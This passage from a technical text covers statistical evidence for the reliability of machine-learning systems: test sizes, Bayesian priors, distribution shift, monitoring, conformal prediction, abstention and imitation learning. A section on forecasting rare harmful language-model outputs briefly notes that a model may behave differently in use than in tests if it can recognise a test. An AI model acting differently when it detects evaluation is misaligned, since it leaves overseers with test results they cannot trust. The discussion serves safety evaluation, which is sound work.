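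Dependent cases are harder to notice. If the classifier gets either all or none of the frames from a landing right, then 3,000 correct frames from 20 landings count as only 20 independent cases, and the upper bound on the error rate is about 14% rather than 0.1%. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) applies the conservative Bayesian approach described below to tests that may be correlated.

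### Failure rates that testing cannot reach

Civil aircraft must meet a limit of $10^{-9}$ catastrophic failures per hour. Littlewood and Strigini consider this reasonable, because it still leaves about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. But Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, showed that nobody can verify such rates by testing. Software that fails with a probability of $10^{-9}$ in a 10-hour mission runs for an average of 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before its first failure. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take an average of 114 years to appear.

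They also examined several ways around this, including removing each bug as it appears and extrapolating the falling failure rate. In one experiment, a program's failure probability per input fell from 98% to 0.08% as programmers removed bugs. If this trend continued, reaching the required rate would take 23 bug removals, and finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years.

Redundancy is another way to try to reduce the testing needed. If three separately written programs each fail on one input in a million, their failures are independent, and the majority decides, the system should fail on only about three inputs in a trillion. However, Knight and Leveson tested 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than independence would predict. Proving that shared failures are rare enough would take as much testing as before. The same objection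 applies to having three networks vote on whether a runway is blocked, particularly if all three were trained on the same archive.

Tests can also run faster than real time. Butler and Finelli found this impractical for flight controls, which process ten or more inputs per second, but it works for systems that rarely act. A system that handles one input a month would need only 16 days of tests if each took a tenth of a second. A classifier that makes one decision per landing is closer to this case, and a computer can process stored images quickly, so the obstacle is the supply of labelled images. Demonstrating a failure rate of $10^{-9}$ per landing would take 3 billion images, and an airport with 1,000 landings a day would need about 8,200 years to provide them.

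Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by asking what someone with no prior knowledge should believe after $t_0$ hours without a failure. With their model of ignorance, the probability of another $t$ hours without one is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}$$

A program that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure has only an even chance of running for another 1,000 without one. It would need to have run for a billion hours without a failure to have an even chance of running for another billion.

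Cars have less extreme targets, but Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, still found the test distances impractical. American drivers cause 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars are no worse, the zero-failure formula requires 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to drive that far. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. If the cars were truly 20% safer than people, showing that they were safer at all would take about 5 billion miles. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so showing that self-driving cars cause injuries no more often than people do takes only about 4 million miles without an injury.

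All these distances depend on the driving being representative. In an email titled *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?* (2016), Martyn Thomas added that the cars must encounter the same range of driving conditions, with the same frequencies, as the human drivers they are compared with. If a hundred cars drove 275 million miles in a sunny suburb, the results would not show how reliable they are in snow.

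### What the developer knew before the test

These calculations ignore what the car's developers know about how they built it. Bayesian inference can include that knowledge. It starts from a prior distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, and updates it with the test results. But few people can justify a complete prior distribution, and when a test produces no failures, the result depends heavily on the details of the prior. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) was an early argument for conservative Bayesian inference, in which an expert states only a partial belief and the calculation uses whichever prior distribution fits that belief and gives the least favourable result.

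Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, applied this to self-driving cars. Their expert believes with probability $\theta$ that the failure rate is no higher than an engineering goal $g$, which is stricter than the rate $\epsilon$ that the test should establish. If there are no failures, the least favourable prior puts probability $\theta$ on a rate of exactly $g$ and the rest just above $\epsilon$. Each mile without a failure is slightly more likely under the lower rate and so raises the odds in its favour. Reaching a confidence of $1-\delta$ takes

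$$n\;\approx\;\frac{1}{\epsilon-g}\,\ln\left(\frac{1-\delta}{\delta}\cdot\frac{1-\theta}{\theta}\right)$$

miles. Suppose the goal is a car 100 times safer than human drivers, and the test only has to show that it is as safe as they are. With 90% prior confidence in the goal, this takes 69 million miles, a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's figure. With 10% prior confidence it takes 476 million.

The formula also shows that the saving comes from the prior, which supplies most of the final confidence. A prior confidence of 90% means odds of 9 to 1, and a final confidence of 95% means odds of 19 to 1, so the 69 million miles only have to roughly double the odds. If the prior confidence is already 95%, the required distance is zero.

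Zhao and colleagues suggest basing the prior on a simple safety system that can stop the car without using machine learning, which engineers can verify by conventional means. The prior could also be based on the developer's track record, but Littlewood and Strigini calculate that after $n$ successes in $n$ similar projects, someone who started with no opinion should expect the next to succeed with probability $(n+1)/(n+2)$. Reaching 90% requires eight earlier cars that met the goal. Showing by driving alone that even one of them was 100 times safer than human drivers would require 27 billion miles.

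The method also cannot establish a rate below the engineering goal, however many miles the cars drive, because the expert expressed no belief about lower rates. After 43 deaths, the same prior requires 79 billion miles to support a death rate 20% below the human one, 16 times as many as the classical test requires. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) concludes that the method could make testing feasible for developers who are already fairly confident. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message from a co-author of the driving study to a mailing list for safety engineers, is more guarded and says that strong claims "remain hard to prove". Salako and Muhammad (2025) extend the method in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, deriving the lowest probability of future operation without failures that is compatible with a set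 of priors.

Zhao and colleagues also consider a car that has driven 69 million miles without a death in one city and then moves to another. If the developer is certain that the second city is no more dangerous, the car needs no further driving. If the developer is 99% confident of this, the car needs another 19 million miles there. At 80% confidence it needs about 170 million, so a small doubt about whether two environments are alike can require more driving than the original test. The figure is this high because the expert's belief in the engineering goal applied only to the first city, and for the second the expert offers only a comparison with the first.

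### Testing for a different mix of conditions

A developer who can say how much the environment might change does not have to rely on degrees of belief. Suppose no kind of image is more than 200 times as frequent in operation as in the test set. As with training, the tolerated error must then be 200 times smaller, so the test needs about 600,000 images instead of 3,000.

This limit on the density ratio fits the runway archive, where 0.1% of images are taken at night, compared with 20% in operation. A sample of 600,000 archive images contains about 600 night images. If the classifier gets all of them right, its error rate on night images is below 0.5% with 95% confidence. Night images make up a fifth of those in operation, so night errors add less than 0.1 percentage points to the overall operating error rate.

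Testing day and night separately takes less effort because only the night images are scarce. The overall error is an average of the day and night errors, weighted by how often each condition occurs, so it cannot exceed the larger of the two. If both are at most 0.1%, the classifier meets the target for any mix of day and night, and the developer does not have to predict the mix. If each test is allowed a 2.5% chance of being misleading, the chance that either one misleads is at most 5%. This requires about 3,700 images per condition, or 7,400 in all.

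If the developer will release the classifier only when it makes no mistakes in either test, 3,000 images per condition are enough. A classifier that makes too many mistakes at night has at most a 5% chance of passing the night test, so its chance of being released is also at most 5%, however well it performs by day. The extra 700 images let the developer rely on one test when the classifier fails the other, for instance to approve the system for day landings only.

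A frequent failure shows up in far fewer test cases. The classifier that is wrong on every night image fails on the first one tested. The large samples are needed only to rule out small error rates.

Testing each condition separately protects against a change in the mix of conditions, but not against a change within a condition. If all the night images come from dry nights at one airport, 3,700 of them provide little evidence about rainy nights at another. The developer could split night into wet and dry, then split each of these by airport, but each split increases the total number of images needed.

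### When conditions multiply

With $K$ conditions, the first approach needs $K\ln(1/\delta)/\epsilon$ images and the second needs $K\ln(K/\delta)/\epsilon$. Each combination of conditions counts separately, because a classifier that handles rain and darkness separately may still fail on a rainy night, so $K$ grows quickly. Ten yes-or-no descriptions, such as night, rain, fog and wet concrete, give 1,024 combinations. The table shows the totals for an error of at most 0.1% in every combination.

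| Yes-or-no descriptions | Combinations | Images if all tests must pass | Images if each result must stand alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 6,000 | 7,400 |
| 3 | 8 | 24,000 | 41,000 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 3.1 million | 10.2 million |
| 20 | 1.05 million | 3.1 billion | 17.7 billion |

Passing every test also becomes harder as the number of combinations grows. A classifier with a true error of 0.01% in every combination has a 74% chance of making no mistakes in one test of 3,000 images, but only a 9% chance of making none in eight such tests. With 1,024 combinations, it would make about 300 mistakes in total and almost certainly fail. The developer would then have to allow some mistakes in each combination, which requires even more images.

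Above about 200 combinations, the single sample of 600,000 images needs fewer images than sampling each combination separately. It also covers conditions nobody listed, as long as none becomes more than 200 times as frequent. But that limit is an assumption about the future. A combination that never occurs in the archive, such as fog on a wet runway at night, would exceed any such limit if it occurred in operation. The developer therefore has to collect new images of it, exclude it from the operational design domain, or argue that a smaller set of conditions determines the error.

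### Forecasting rare failures of language models

Language models handle so many queries that even very rare failures occur. If a model answers 900 test queries without a harmful response, the zero-failure rule gives an upper bound of about 0.33% on its failure rate. At that upper bound, the model would give about 300 harmful responses to 90,000 queries.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more information from each query. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same query can produce a refusal many times and a harmful answer once. They estimate the probability of a harmful answer for every test query, even if no harmful answer has appeared, and examine how the highest of these probabilities grow with the number of queries. Let $Q(n)$ be the probability that only one query in $n$ reaches or exceeds. They assume that for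 large $n$

$$-\ln Q(n)\;\approx\;c\,n^{-b}$$

with constants $b$ and $c$ fitted to the ten most dangerous test queries. The assumption comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample.

For example, suppose that one test query in 100 has at least a 0.01% chance of producing a harmful answer, and one in 1,000 has at least a 0.1% chance. The values of $-\ln Q$ are 9.2 and 6.9, so each tenfold increase in $n$ multiplies $-\ln Q$ by 0.75. Two more tenfold increases give 3.9, so the worst of 100,000 queries should have about a 2% chance of producing a harmful answer.

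Jones and colleagues tested this on models from 2024, with generated queries about how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They mostly used the probability of one specific harmful answer, because it takes little compute to calculate. When they used 900 queries to forecast the result for 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all the sample sizes they tried, the share was 72%, and the forecasts were too low 34% of the time. Such forecasts are useful for deciding where to look for problems, but the fitted line, like a learning curve, gives no $\delta$. The largest test covered three orders of magnitude, and a forecast for billions of queries would be valid only if the same line continued that far.

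Estimating the probabilities takes many samples when harmful answers are rare. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 harmful queries when they took its most likely response. When they drew 10,000 responses per query, 74% of the queries produced at least one harmful answer. To avoid drawing so many, they alter the model's internal signals to make harmful answers more common, then weight each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. This takes 10 to 20 times fewer samples. These are ideal conditions for importance weighting because both probabilities can be calculated exactly, unlike the probability that users will ask a given question.

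Both methods are weakest in how they treat the distribution of user queries. Jones and colleagues assume that test queries and user queries come from the same distribution, and say they did not study shifts between them. They hope that past queries are representative of future ones, but acknowledge that attackers adapt and that people find new uses for models. For their forecasts, they also assume that a model behaves the same in use as in tests, which may be false if the model can recognise a test.

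Angell and colleagues showed how much a query's exact wording matters. They had another model rephrase each harmful query in 25 ways without changing its meaning or trying to trick the target. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the probability of a harmful answer from the model Phi-4 rose from about one in a million to 19%. They then used 30% of the rephrased queries to accurately forecast the risk on the other 70%. But they had split the queries at random, so both parts contained versions of the same original questions. The result therefore supports forecasts for more queries of the same kind but not for new topics.

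In the numerical example above, a shift can have the same effect as a much larger deployment. If attackers made the most dangerous queries 100 times as common, 100,000 queries would carry the same risk as 10 million without the shift. The worst of them would then have about an 11% probability of producing a harmful answer, instead of 2%. No one could detect this change from the original test queries.

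## Checking in operation that the assumption still holds

Tests on archive images or past queries support a claim about operation only if the operating data follow the distribution the developer assumed. Monitoring uses data from operation to check that assumption. Some checks need only the inputs, while others also need the correct answers.

Suppose 0.1% of an airport's landings are at night, as in the runway archive, and the share then rises to 20%. The monitor can distinguish night images from day images by brightness, without labels. It draws 30 images at random and raises an alarm if at least two are dark. The alarm is raised in about one sample in 2,300 at the old share and in 99% of samples at the new share.

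Suppose the classifier's error rate doubles from 0.1% to 0.2%. On 8,000 labelled images, it makes about 8 mistakes at the old rate and 16 at the new one. If the monitor raises an alarm at 14 mistakes, the false-alarm probability is about 3%, but the chance of catching the doubling is only about 73%. With 16,000 images and an alarm at 24 mistakes, the chance of catching the doubling rises to about 94%. At 1,000 landings a day, collecting 8,000 labelled images would take eight days if people labelled every image and more than two years if they labelled 1% of them. By the time the alarm came, the classifier would have made at least 14 mistakes on real landings.

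The second task takes more images mainly because the change is smaller. If the error rate jumped from 0.1% to 20%, 30 labelled images would be enough to detect it. Labelling also adds to the cost of each image, and often to the delay.

The 30-image check works only because the developer knew to watch brightness. Monitoring for every possible change in the inputs takes far more data. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023) note in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* that even in simple cases, testing whether two distributions are close takes a number of samples that grows exponentially with the number of measurements in each sample. The 30 images also have to be a random sample from a long enough period, since 30 consecutive landings after sunset would all be at night whatever the overall share of night landings.

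An alarm that the inputs have changed does not show that the classifier has got worse. The classifier that errs only by day becomes slightly more accurate when night landings increase. Conversely, a new rule about what counts as a blockage can raise the error rate without any change in the images.

### Tracking the error itself

In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) monitor the error rate and ignore shifts that do not raise it much. Their method needs correct answers for at least some cases, though these can arrive late.

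Repeating an ordinary test does not work. A monthly test with a 5% false-alarm probability has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, even if nothing changes. Dividing the 5% among all future tests fixes this but makes each test less sensitive. Podkopaev and Ramdas instead use a confidence sequence, a series of limits that all hold at once with a stated probability, however often anyone looks at them. The procedure has three steps:

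1. Before release, use a labelled sample to calculate an upper limit $U_0$ on the error under the original conditions.
2. After each labelled case in operation, calculate a lower limit $L_t$ on the average error over the first $t$ cases.
3. Raise an alarm when $L_t > U_0+\tau$, where $\tau$ is the increase the developer will tolerate.

If the average error never exceeds the original error by more than $\tau$, the probability of any false alarm over the system's lifetime is at most $\delta$. This bound holds even if the operating distribution changes from case to case, as long as the cases are independent.

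In one experiment, Podkopaev and Ramdas distorted handwritten digits in several ways and set the tolerance at 10 percentage points. Only moving the digits sideways or up and down consistently set off an alarm, although this distortion looks the mildest to a person. A monitor that compared how the images looked could easily have given the wrong warning.

The average error since release reacts slowly to a late change. Suppose the runway classifier runs for a year with an error of 0.1%, which then jumps to 1.1%, and the tolerance is an increase of half a percentage point. With constant traffic, the average crosses the limit only after another year. A developer can avoid this delay by starting a new test at every step and acting on the first alarm from any of them. However, the guarantee is then only that false alarms are at least $1/\delta$ steps apart on average, which is 20 steps for a $\delta$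 of 5%. For a related method, *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) shows that smaller increases in error take longer to detect on average.

For a safety claim, the more serious problem is that $\delta$ limits false alarms but not missed alarms. A monitor with too few labels will not raise an alarm whatever happens. The developer can instead calculate an upper limit on the operating error and allow operation only while that limit is below the target. For a 1% target, this takes at least 299 labelled operating images without a mistake, and somewhat more if the limit has to hold at all times. Until the developer has those labels, the safety claim depends on the tests before release.

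### Saving labels with a second model

A second model's predictions can stand in for some of the missing labels. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, estimate the deployed model's error rate from how often it disagrees with a second model on unlabelled cases. They then use a few labelled cases to measure the difference between the disagreement rate and the true error rate, and correct the estimate by that difference. The corrected estimate is right on average even if the second model is poor, and the false-alarm guarantee still holds. A good second model makes the estimate less noisy.

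The monitor received one labelled and 15 unlabelled cases per step, with an allowed false-alarm rate of 25%. In an image task with gradually increasing noise, the average error crossed the limit at step 600. The method that combined labelled and unlabelled cases raised an alarm around step 760, and the method that used only labelled cases did so around step 800. A method that used no labels raised no alarm during the experiment. For a language model that began to receive harder questions, the error crossed the limit at step 280. The combined method raised an alarm around step 500 and the labelled-only method around step 530.

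In the image task, the unlabelled data thus reduced the number of labelled cases needed after the crossing from 200 to about 160, which is useful but still leaves most of the labelling to be done. Both shifts were simulated, with correct labels that arrived immediately. In the field, labels can be wrong in the same way as the training data. Epic's first sepsis model learned from billing codes, so a monitor that used the same codes would have tracked the wrong outcome.

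### How much of the past still counts

Developers can also use labels from operation to retrain the classifier. If the distribution drifts, they have to decide how far back the training images should go. A short window of recent images gives a noisy estimate, and a long one includes images from conditions that no longer apply.

Mohri and Muñoz Medina (2012), in *New Analysis and Algorithm for Learning with Drifting Distributions*, put this trade-off into a bound. Let $\Delta$ be the most that any classifier's error can change from one image to the next. If training uses the latest $m$ images and the class has VC dimension $d$, the error on the next image exceeds the lowest in the class by at most about

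$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{m}}+m\Delta$$

leaving out constants and the term for $\delta$. The first part shrinks as the window grows, and the second part increases. They balance when $m$ is about $(d/\Delta^2)^{1/3}$, which gives an excess error of about $(d\Delta)^{1/3}$. The table applies this to the runway classifier, with $d=11$ and 1,000 labelled landings a day.

| Most the error can drift in a year | Best window | Time covered | Excess error |
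|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points | 1.1 million images | 3 years | 0.3 points |
| 1 point | 245,000 images | 8 months | 0.7 points |
| 10 points | 53,000 images | 8 weeks | 1.4 points |

Drift therefore limits the useful sample size. With a drift of one point a year, this bound implies that a developer with five years of labelled images has reason to discard most of them. The bound cannot guarantee an excess error below 0.7 points, however many past images are used. Slowing the drift a hundredfold reduces the excess error by less than a factor of five. Earlier work had proved that, up to a constant, no method can improve on $(d\Delta)^{1/3}$ if $\Delta$ is the only information available about the drift.

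Developers rarely know $\Delta$. *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift* (Mazzetto and Upfal, 2023) shows how to choose a window without it. The algorithm starts with the newest examples and tests whether to double the window. In each test, it finds the classifier whose error differs most between the current window and the doubled one. If sampling noise could explain that difference, it doubles the window and tests again. Otherwise, it stops.

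The guarantee is within a constant factor of the one for the best window. It can be much better than the table suggests if the distribution moves back and forth, because old images then remain relevant. But the proof multiplies the sampling-error term by 21, so the result is more useful for choosing a window than for certifying an error. The algorithm must also find the function with the fewest mistakes on a relabelled sample, which is computationally hard for many function classes. Mazzetto and Upfal show that an approximate solution is enough, but it gives a weaker guarantee.

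These bounds cover only the current distribution or the next case, so a developer who relies on them has to keep collecting labels and recalculating the bounds.

### Prediction sets under a known shift

Another approach lets the model's stated uncertainty grow when conditions change. Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a set of answers that contains the correct one with a chosen probability. Suppose a runway system estimates the distance to an obstacle in metres. The developer runs the finished model on 999 fresh labelled images and sorts its errors by size. For 90% coverage, the system reports its estimate plus or minus the 900th smallest error. If a new image comes from the same distribution, its error is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 1,000, so the interval contains the true distance at least 90% of the time. This holds for any model, including a large network,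 because the calculation does not involve a hypothesis class.

The coverage can fail under a shift. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, restore it by weighting each past error by the density ratio $w(x)$ of its input. The new image has an unknown error, so the method treats that error as infinite and gives it the share

$$\frac{w(x)}{w(x_1)+\dots+w(x_n)+w(x)}$$

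of the total weight, where $x$ is the new image and $x_1,\dots,x_n$ are the past ones. The interval is infinitely wide if this share is above 10%.

On the runway, night images have a weight of 200 and day images about 0.8. If one of the 999 images shows night, a new night image gets 17% of the weight, so its 90% interval is infinite and the system can only report that the obstacle may be at any distance. A finite 90% interval at night requires about 1,800 archive images, and a finite 99% interval requires about 19,800. An infinite interval is useless for landing, but it shows that the archive has too few night images.

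Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of aerofoil noise, aiming for 90% coverage. An artificial shift reduced the coverage of ordinary intervals to 82.2%. Weighting with the true density ratios raised it to 90.8%, and weighting with estimated ratios raised it to 91.0%. Coverage varied more between trials than it did without a shift, entirely because the effective sample size was smaller.

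Each input had only five measurements, and one of the two methods for estimating the density ratios assumed exactly the form of shift that the experiment created. The ratios would be much harder to estimate for raw images. The guarantee also requires covariate shift, and it fails for conditions that never occur in the archive. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) calls a known covariate shift a "somewhat restricted case", though a practical one.

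*Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees* (2023) presents a method that does not require knowing the shift exactly. The developer names a family of possible shifts, and the method guarantees coverage for every shift in it. If the family contains every mix of day and night, coverage is guaranteed to be at least 90% both by day and by night. The developer still has to name the conditions, as with separate tests by day and night.

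### Letting the classifier abstain

A binary classifier can abstain where another model would give a wide interval. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) uses abstention to prove a guarantee for any operating distribution, even one that does not overlap with the training distribution. The guarantee requires that a single rule in the hypothesis class give the correct answers in both distributions.

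Their learner receives $n$ labelled training examples and $n$ unlabelled operating examples:

1. It trains a classifier $h$ in the usual way.
2. It searches the class for another function that agrees with $h$ on every training example but disagrees with it on many operating examples.
3. If it finds one, it abstains on every input where the two disagree.
4. It repeats the search on the remaining inputs until no such function disagrees with $h$ on more than a share $\epsilon$ of the operating examples.

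The correct rule agrees with $h$ on the training examples, so if $h$ were still often wrong in operation, the search would find the correct rule. In the example of cats and dogs with a coloured pixel, the learner would find the two conflicting rules and abstain on every photo in operation.

With probability at least $1-\delta$, the classifier gives a wrong answer on at most $2\epsilon$ of operating cases and abstains on at most $\epsilon$ of training cases, where

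$$\epsilon=\sqrt{\frac{8d\ln(2n)}{n}}+\frac{8\ln(16/\delta)}{n}$$

For the runway, limiting wrong answers to 1% takes about 66 million labelled archive images and as many unlabelled images from operation. Without a shift, 91,000 labelled images were enough. A better proof could reduce the constants, but Goldwasser and colleagues show that in the worst case the number must grow with $d/\epsilon^2$ rather than $d/\epsilon$. The learner needs at most $1/\epsilon$ searches, or 200 here, but each must find the best function in the class exactly.

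The theorem does not limit how often the classifier abstains in operation. In the runway example, it may abstain on 0.5% of archive images, which is enough to include every night image. Its abstention rate in operation could then be as high as 20.4%. The classifier would make few mistakes but might not work at night at all, so the airport would need another way to check the runway. A developer can measure the abstention rate without labels before relying on the system.

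The assumption of a perfect rule also matters, because if even the best function is wrong on a share $\eta$ of cases in both distributions, no learner can guarantee that errors and abstentions together stay below the order of $\sqrt{\eta}$. If the best function is wrong on one case in 10,000, for example, the lowest combined rate that can be guaranteed is about 1%, ignoring constants. Goldwasser and colleagues warn that uneven abstention can be harmful, for example when a face classifier has seen few people with dark skin. In such cases they recommend collecting more varied training data, even at greater expense.

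### Rejecting the whole sample

The learner of Klivans and colleagues makes a single decision about all the operating data. It compares labelled training examples with unlabelled operating examples, then either returns a classifier or rejects the sample. The method has to meet two conditions, each with probability at least $1-\delta$:

- If it returns a classifier, the classifier's operating error is at most $\epsilon$.
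- If the inputs have the same distribution in training and operation, it returns a classifier.

The first condition holds for any distribution of operating inputs, again provided that one rule in the class gives the correct answers on both training and operating data. The developer no longer has to assume that the shift between the two is small, because the learner tests whether the shift matters for this class of rules.

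In principle, the distance bound provides such a test, but all known ways to compute the distance take exponential time, even for linear classifiers. Klivans and colleagues instead compare averages between the training and operating data, such as the average brightness and the average product of brightness and contrast, up to products of $k$ measurements. If these averages match, any low-degree polynomial that fits the training data also fits the operating data, and such polynomials can approximate many useful classifiers. In the runway example, the jump in night landings would change the average brightness, so the learner would reject the sample.

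The faster algorithms from Klivans and colleagues need training inputs with a convenient distribution, such as a bell curve in every direction. For linear classifiers with $n$ measurements and error $\epsilon$, the computing time is about $n^{\log(1/\epsilon)}$ if some classifier in the class is perfect. Otherwise, their general method takes about $n^{1/\epsilon^2}$. With ten measurements, a 1% error and every constant set to 1, these are about 40,000 and $10^{10{,}000}$ steps. A much faster algorithm exists for linear classifiers whose boundary passes through the origin. For some richer classes, they prove that any such learner needs exponential time, far more than learning without a shift.

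When no function is perfect, the guaranteed error also includes a multiple of the best joint error $\lambda$, which is provably unavoidable. As with the distance bound, one cannot tell from unlabelled data whether $\lambda$ is small. The second condition is also weak in practice, because it allows the learner to reject after any shift, even a harmless one. An airport whose traffic changes with the seasons might get rejections for most of the year.

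### Detectors that have seen only familiar data

Many monitors judge each input as it arrives, using only what they learned before release. According to Torens and Gupta's summary in *Assurance Strategies for Safe AI Operation*, aviation certification guidance makes supervision of the operating conditions mandatory. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026) build such a monitor in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* by constructing the operational design domain from recorded conditions. Each recorded condition has an influence that fades with distance, and a new condition counts as inside the domain if the combined influence is high enough. They avoid neural networks because a learned detector would need its own training data, safety argument and operational design domain.

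The monitor's threshold is set by conformal prediction on held-out familiar conditions, which limits how often the monitor excludes a legitimate condition. Known examples from outside the domain must also fall below the threshold. Neither step limits how often the monitor will accept an unrecorded kind of condition. The runway system might encounter a new type of obstacle that produces the same ten measurements as clear concrete. No detector that uses only those measurements could distinguish the two, however many archive images it had been trained on.

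Fang (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, studied when a learner can recognise classes absent from training. The paper gives a condition that any learnable case must meet and uses it to prove that detection cannot be learned in several settings. It also identifies practical settings where detection can be learned. These results are compatible with the abstention guarantee of Goldwasser and colleagues, whose learner sees unlabelled operating data and assumes that the labelling rule stays the same.

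Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) show in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* that several of the negative results depend on requiring uniform learnability, which means that one sample size has to work for every case the theory allows. Under non-uniform learnability, the number of examples needed may depend on the case, and some problems that are unlearnable under the uniform requirement become learnable. This helps explain why detectors can work well in practice. But a developer who does not know which unfamiliar images will appear cannot use such a result to calculate in advance how many examples are needed.

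## When the model's own behaviour changes the data

The last section covered monitors for changes that a runway classifier does not cause, such as an increase in night landings. Many models, however, influence their own future inputs. A steering system's last turn affects its next camera image, and a chatbot's last answer becomes part of its next input. The operating distribution then depends on the model, so nobody can sample it before the model exists, and retraining the model changes the distribution again.

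### How small errors build up

Suppose the airport buys a vehicle that drives itself along the runway to look for obstacles. Once a second, a classifier chooses between steering left and right, and a run takes 100 steps. The training images come from runs with a human driver, and the labels are the driver's choices. This is imitation learning, in which a model learns to copy an expert.

The driver always stayed close to the centre line, so hardly any training image shows the view from the runway's edge. One wrong turn can take the vehicle to the edge, where the classifier may keep making mistakes. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the cost of such mistakes can grow with the square of the length of the run. The argument has three steps:

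1. Let $\epsilon_t$ be the probability that the classifier disagrees with the driver at step $t$ when the driver is steering, and let $\epsilon$ be the average over all $T$ steps.
2. Until its first mistake, the classifier takes the vehicle exactly where the driver would have taken it. The probability that the first mistake happens at step $t$ is therefore at most $\epsilon_t$.
3. In the worst case, the classifier is wrong at every step from then on, which is at most $T$ steps. The expected number of mistakes is therefore at most $T\epsilon_1+\dots+T\epsilon_T=T^2\epsilon$.

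With an error rate of 1% and 100 steps, the bound is 100 mistakes, which is vacuous because a run has only 100 steps. If the classifier has a 1% chance of a first mistake at each step and never recovers from it, it makes an average of about 37 mistakes per run, compared with one per 100 images on the driver's images.

Mistakes can also build up when recovery is possible. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites an example in which a model predicts each item of a sequence from the one before. If one mistake makes every later item wrong until another mistake cancels it, the paper's formula gives about 29 mistakes in 100 steps at a 1% error rate.

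### Collecting data while the learner drives

The bound is much better if $\epsilon$ is the error on the images that occur when the classifier itself steers. Ross and colleagues prove that the extra cost of a run is then at most $uT\epsilon$, where $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. They compare a run in which the classifier steers for $t$ steps before the expert takes over with one in which it steers for $t+1$ steps. The two runs differ by one decision, which adds at most $u$ when it is wrong. Summing these differences over all $T$ steps gives the bound.

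If a run is scored by the number of disagreements with the expert, $u$ is 1. The table uses this value to give sample sizes for a target of at most one extra mistake per run. The sizes come from the closed formula of Blumer and colleagues, applied to a linear classifier that uses ten measurements and fits every example.

| Steps per run | Images from the driver's runs | Images from the classifier's own runs |
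|---|---|---|
| 10 | 91,000 | 6,200 |
| 100 | 15 million | 91,000 |
| 1,000 | 2.1 billion | 1.2 million |

Each image has to come from a different run to count as independent. A developer also could not follow the last column directly as a plan, because those images come from the finished classifier's runs and the developer cannot collect them before training it.

Ross and colleagues get around this with an algorithm called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation:

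1. Train a controller on the expert's runs.
2. Let the controller drive, and record the situations it meets.
3. Ask the expert for the right action in each of those situations.
4. Add these examples to the training data, retrain, and return to step 2.

After the last round, the developer keeps the controller that did best in validation. With unlimited runs in each round, it takes a number of rounds roughly proportional to $T$ for at least one controller to have an error on its own runs close to the lowest that any single controller could achieve on the data from all rounds. With only a few runs per round, the proven number of rounds grows as $T^2\ln(1/\delta)$, or about 30,000 for the runway vehicle if constants are ignored. A sharper proof might reduce this to about 300. If one wrong action can ruin the whole run, $u$ is as large as $T$ and the advantage in the bound disappears.

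In a kart-racing game, more laps by the human expert did not improve a controller trained only on those laps, because the laps were all alike and never showed how to recover from a mistake. With DAgger, the controller stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds of about 1,000 examples each. In *Super Mario Bros.*, the controller trained only on the expert's play often got stuck against obstacles, because the expert always jumped early and the training data did not show how to get free. In a handwriting task, where the model's earlier predictions made up only a small part of each input, accuracy rose only from 83.6% to 85.5%.

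A finished controller is easier to check, because the rule that a 1% claim needs 299 cases without a mistake applies to whole runs, no matter how errors build up within each run. But the developer has to let the controller drive, because a test on recorded images measures its error only in places the human driver went.

### When the squared growth disappears

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that the squared growth can be avoided even when all the data come from the expert. They count whole runs instead of steps. If the expert always takes the same action in the same situation, the probability that learner and expert disagree at least once during a run is the same whichever of them chooses the actions, because both produce the same run up to the first disagreement. An i.i.d. sample of the expert's runs therefore represents this probability fairly.

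Their learner minimises the logarithmic loss, which penalises a low probability for the expert's action and is also the usual loss for training language models. With $n$ recorded runs, a class of $|\Pi|$ possible controllers and a total reward of at most $R$ per run, the learner's average reward falls short of the expert's by at most

$$\frac{8R\ln(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

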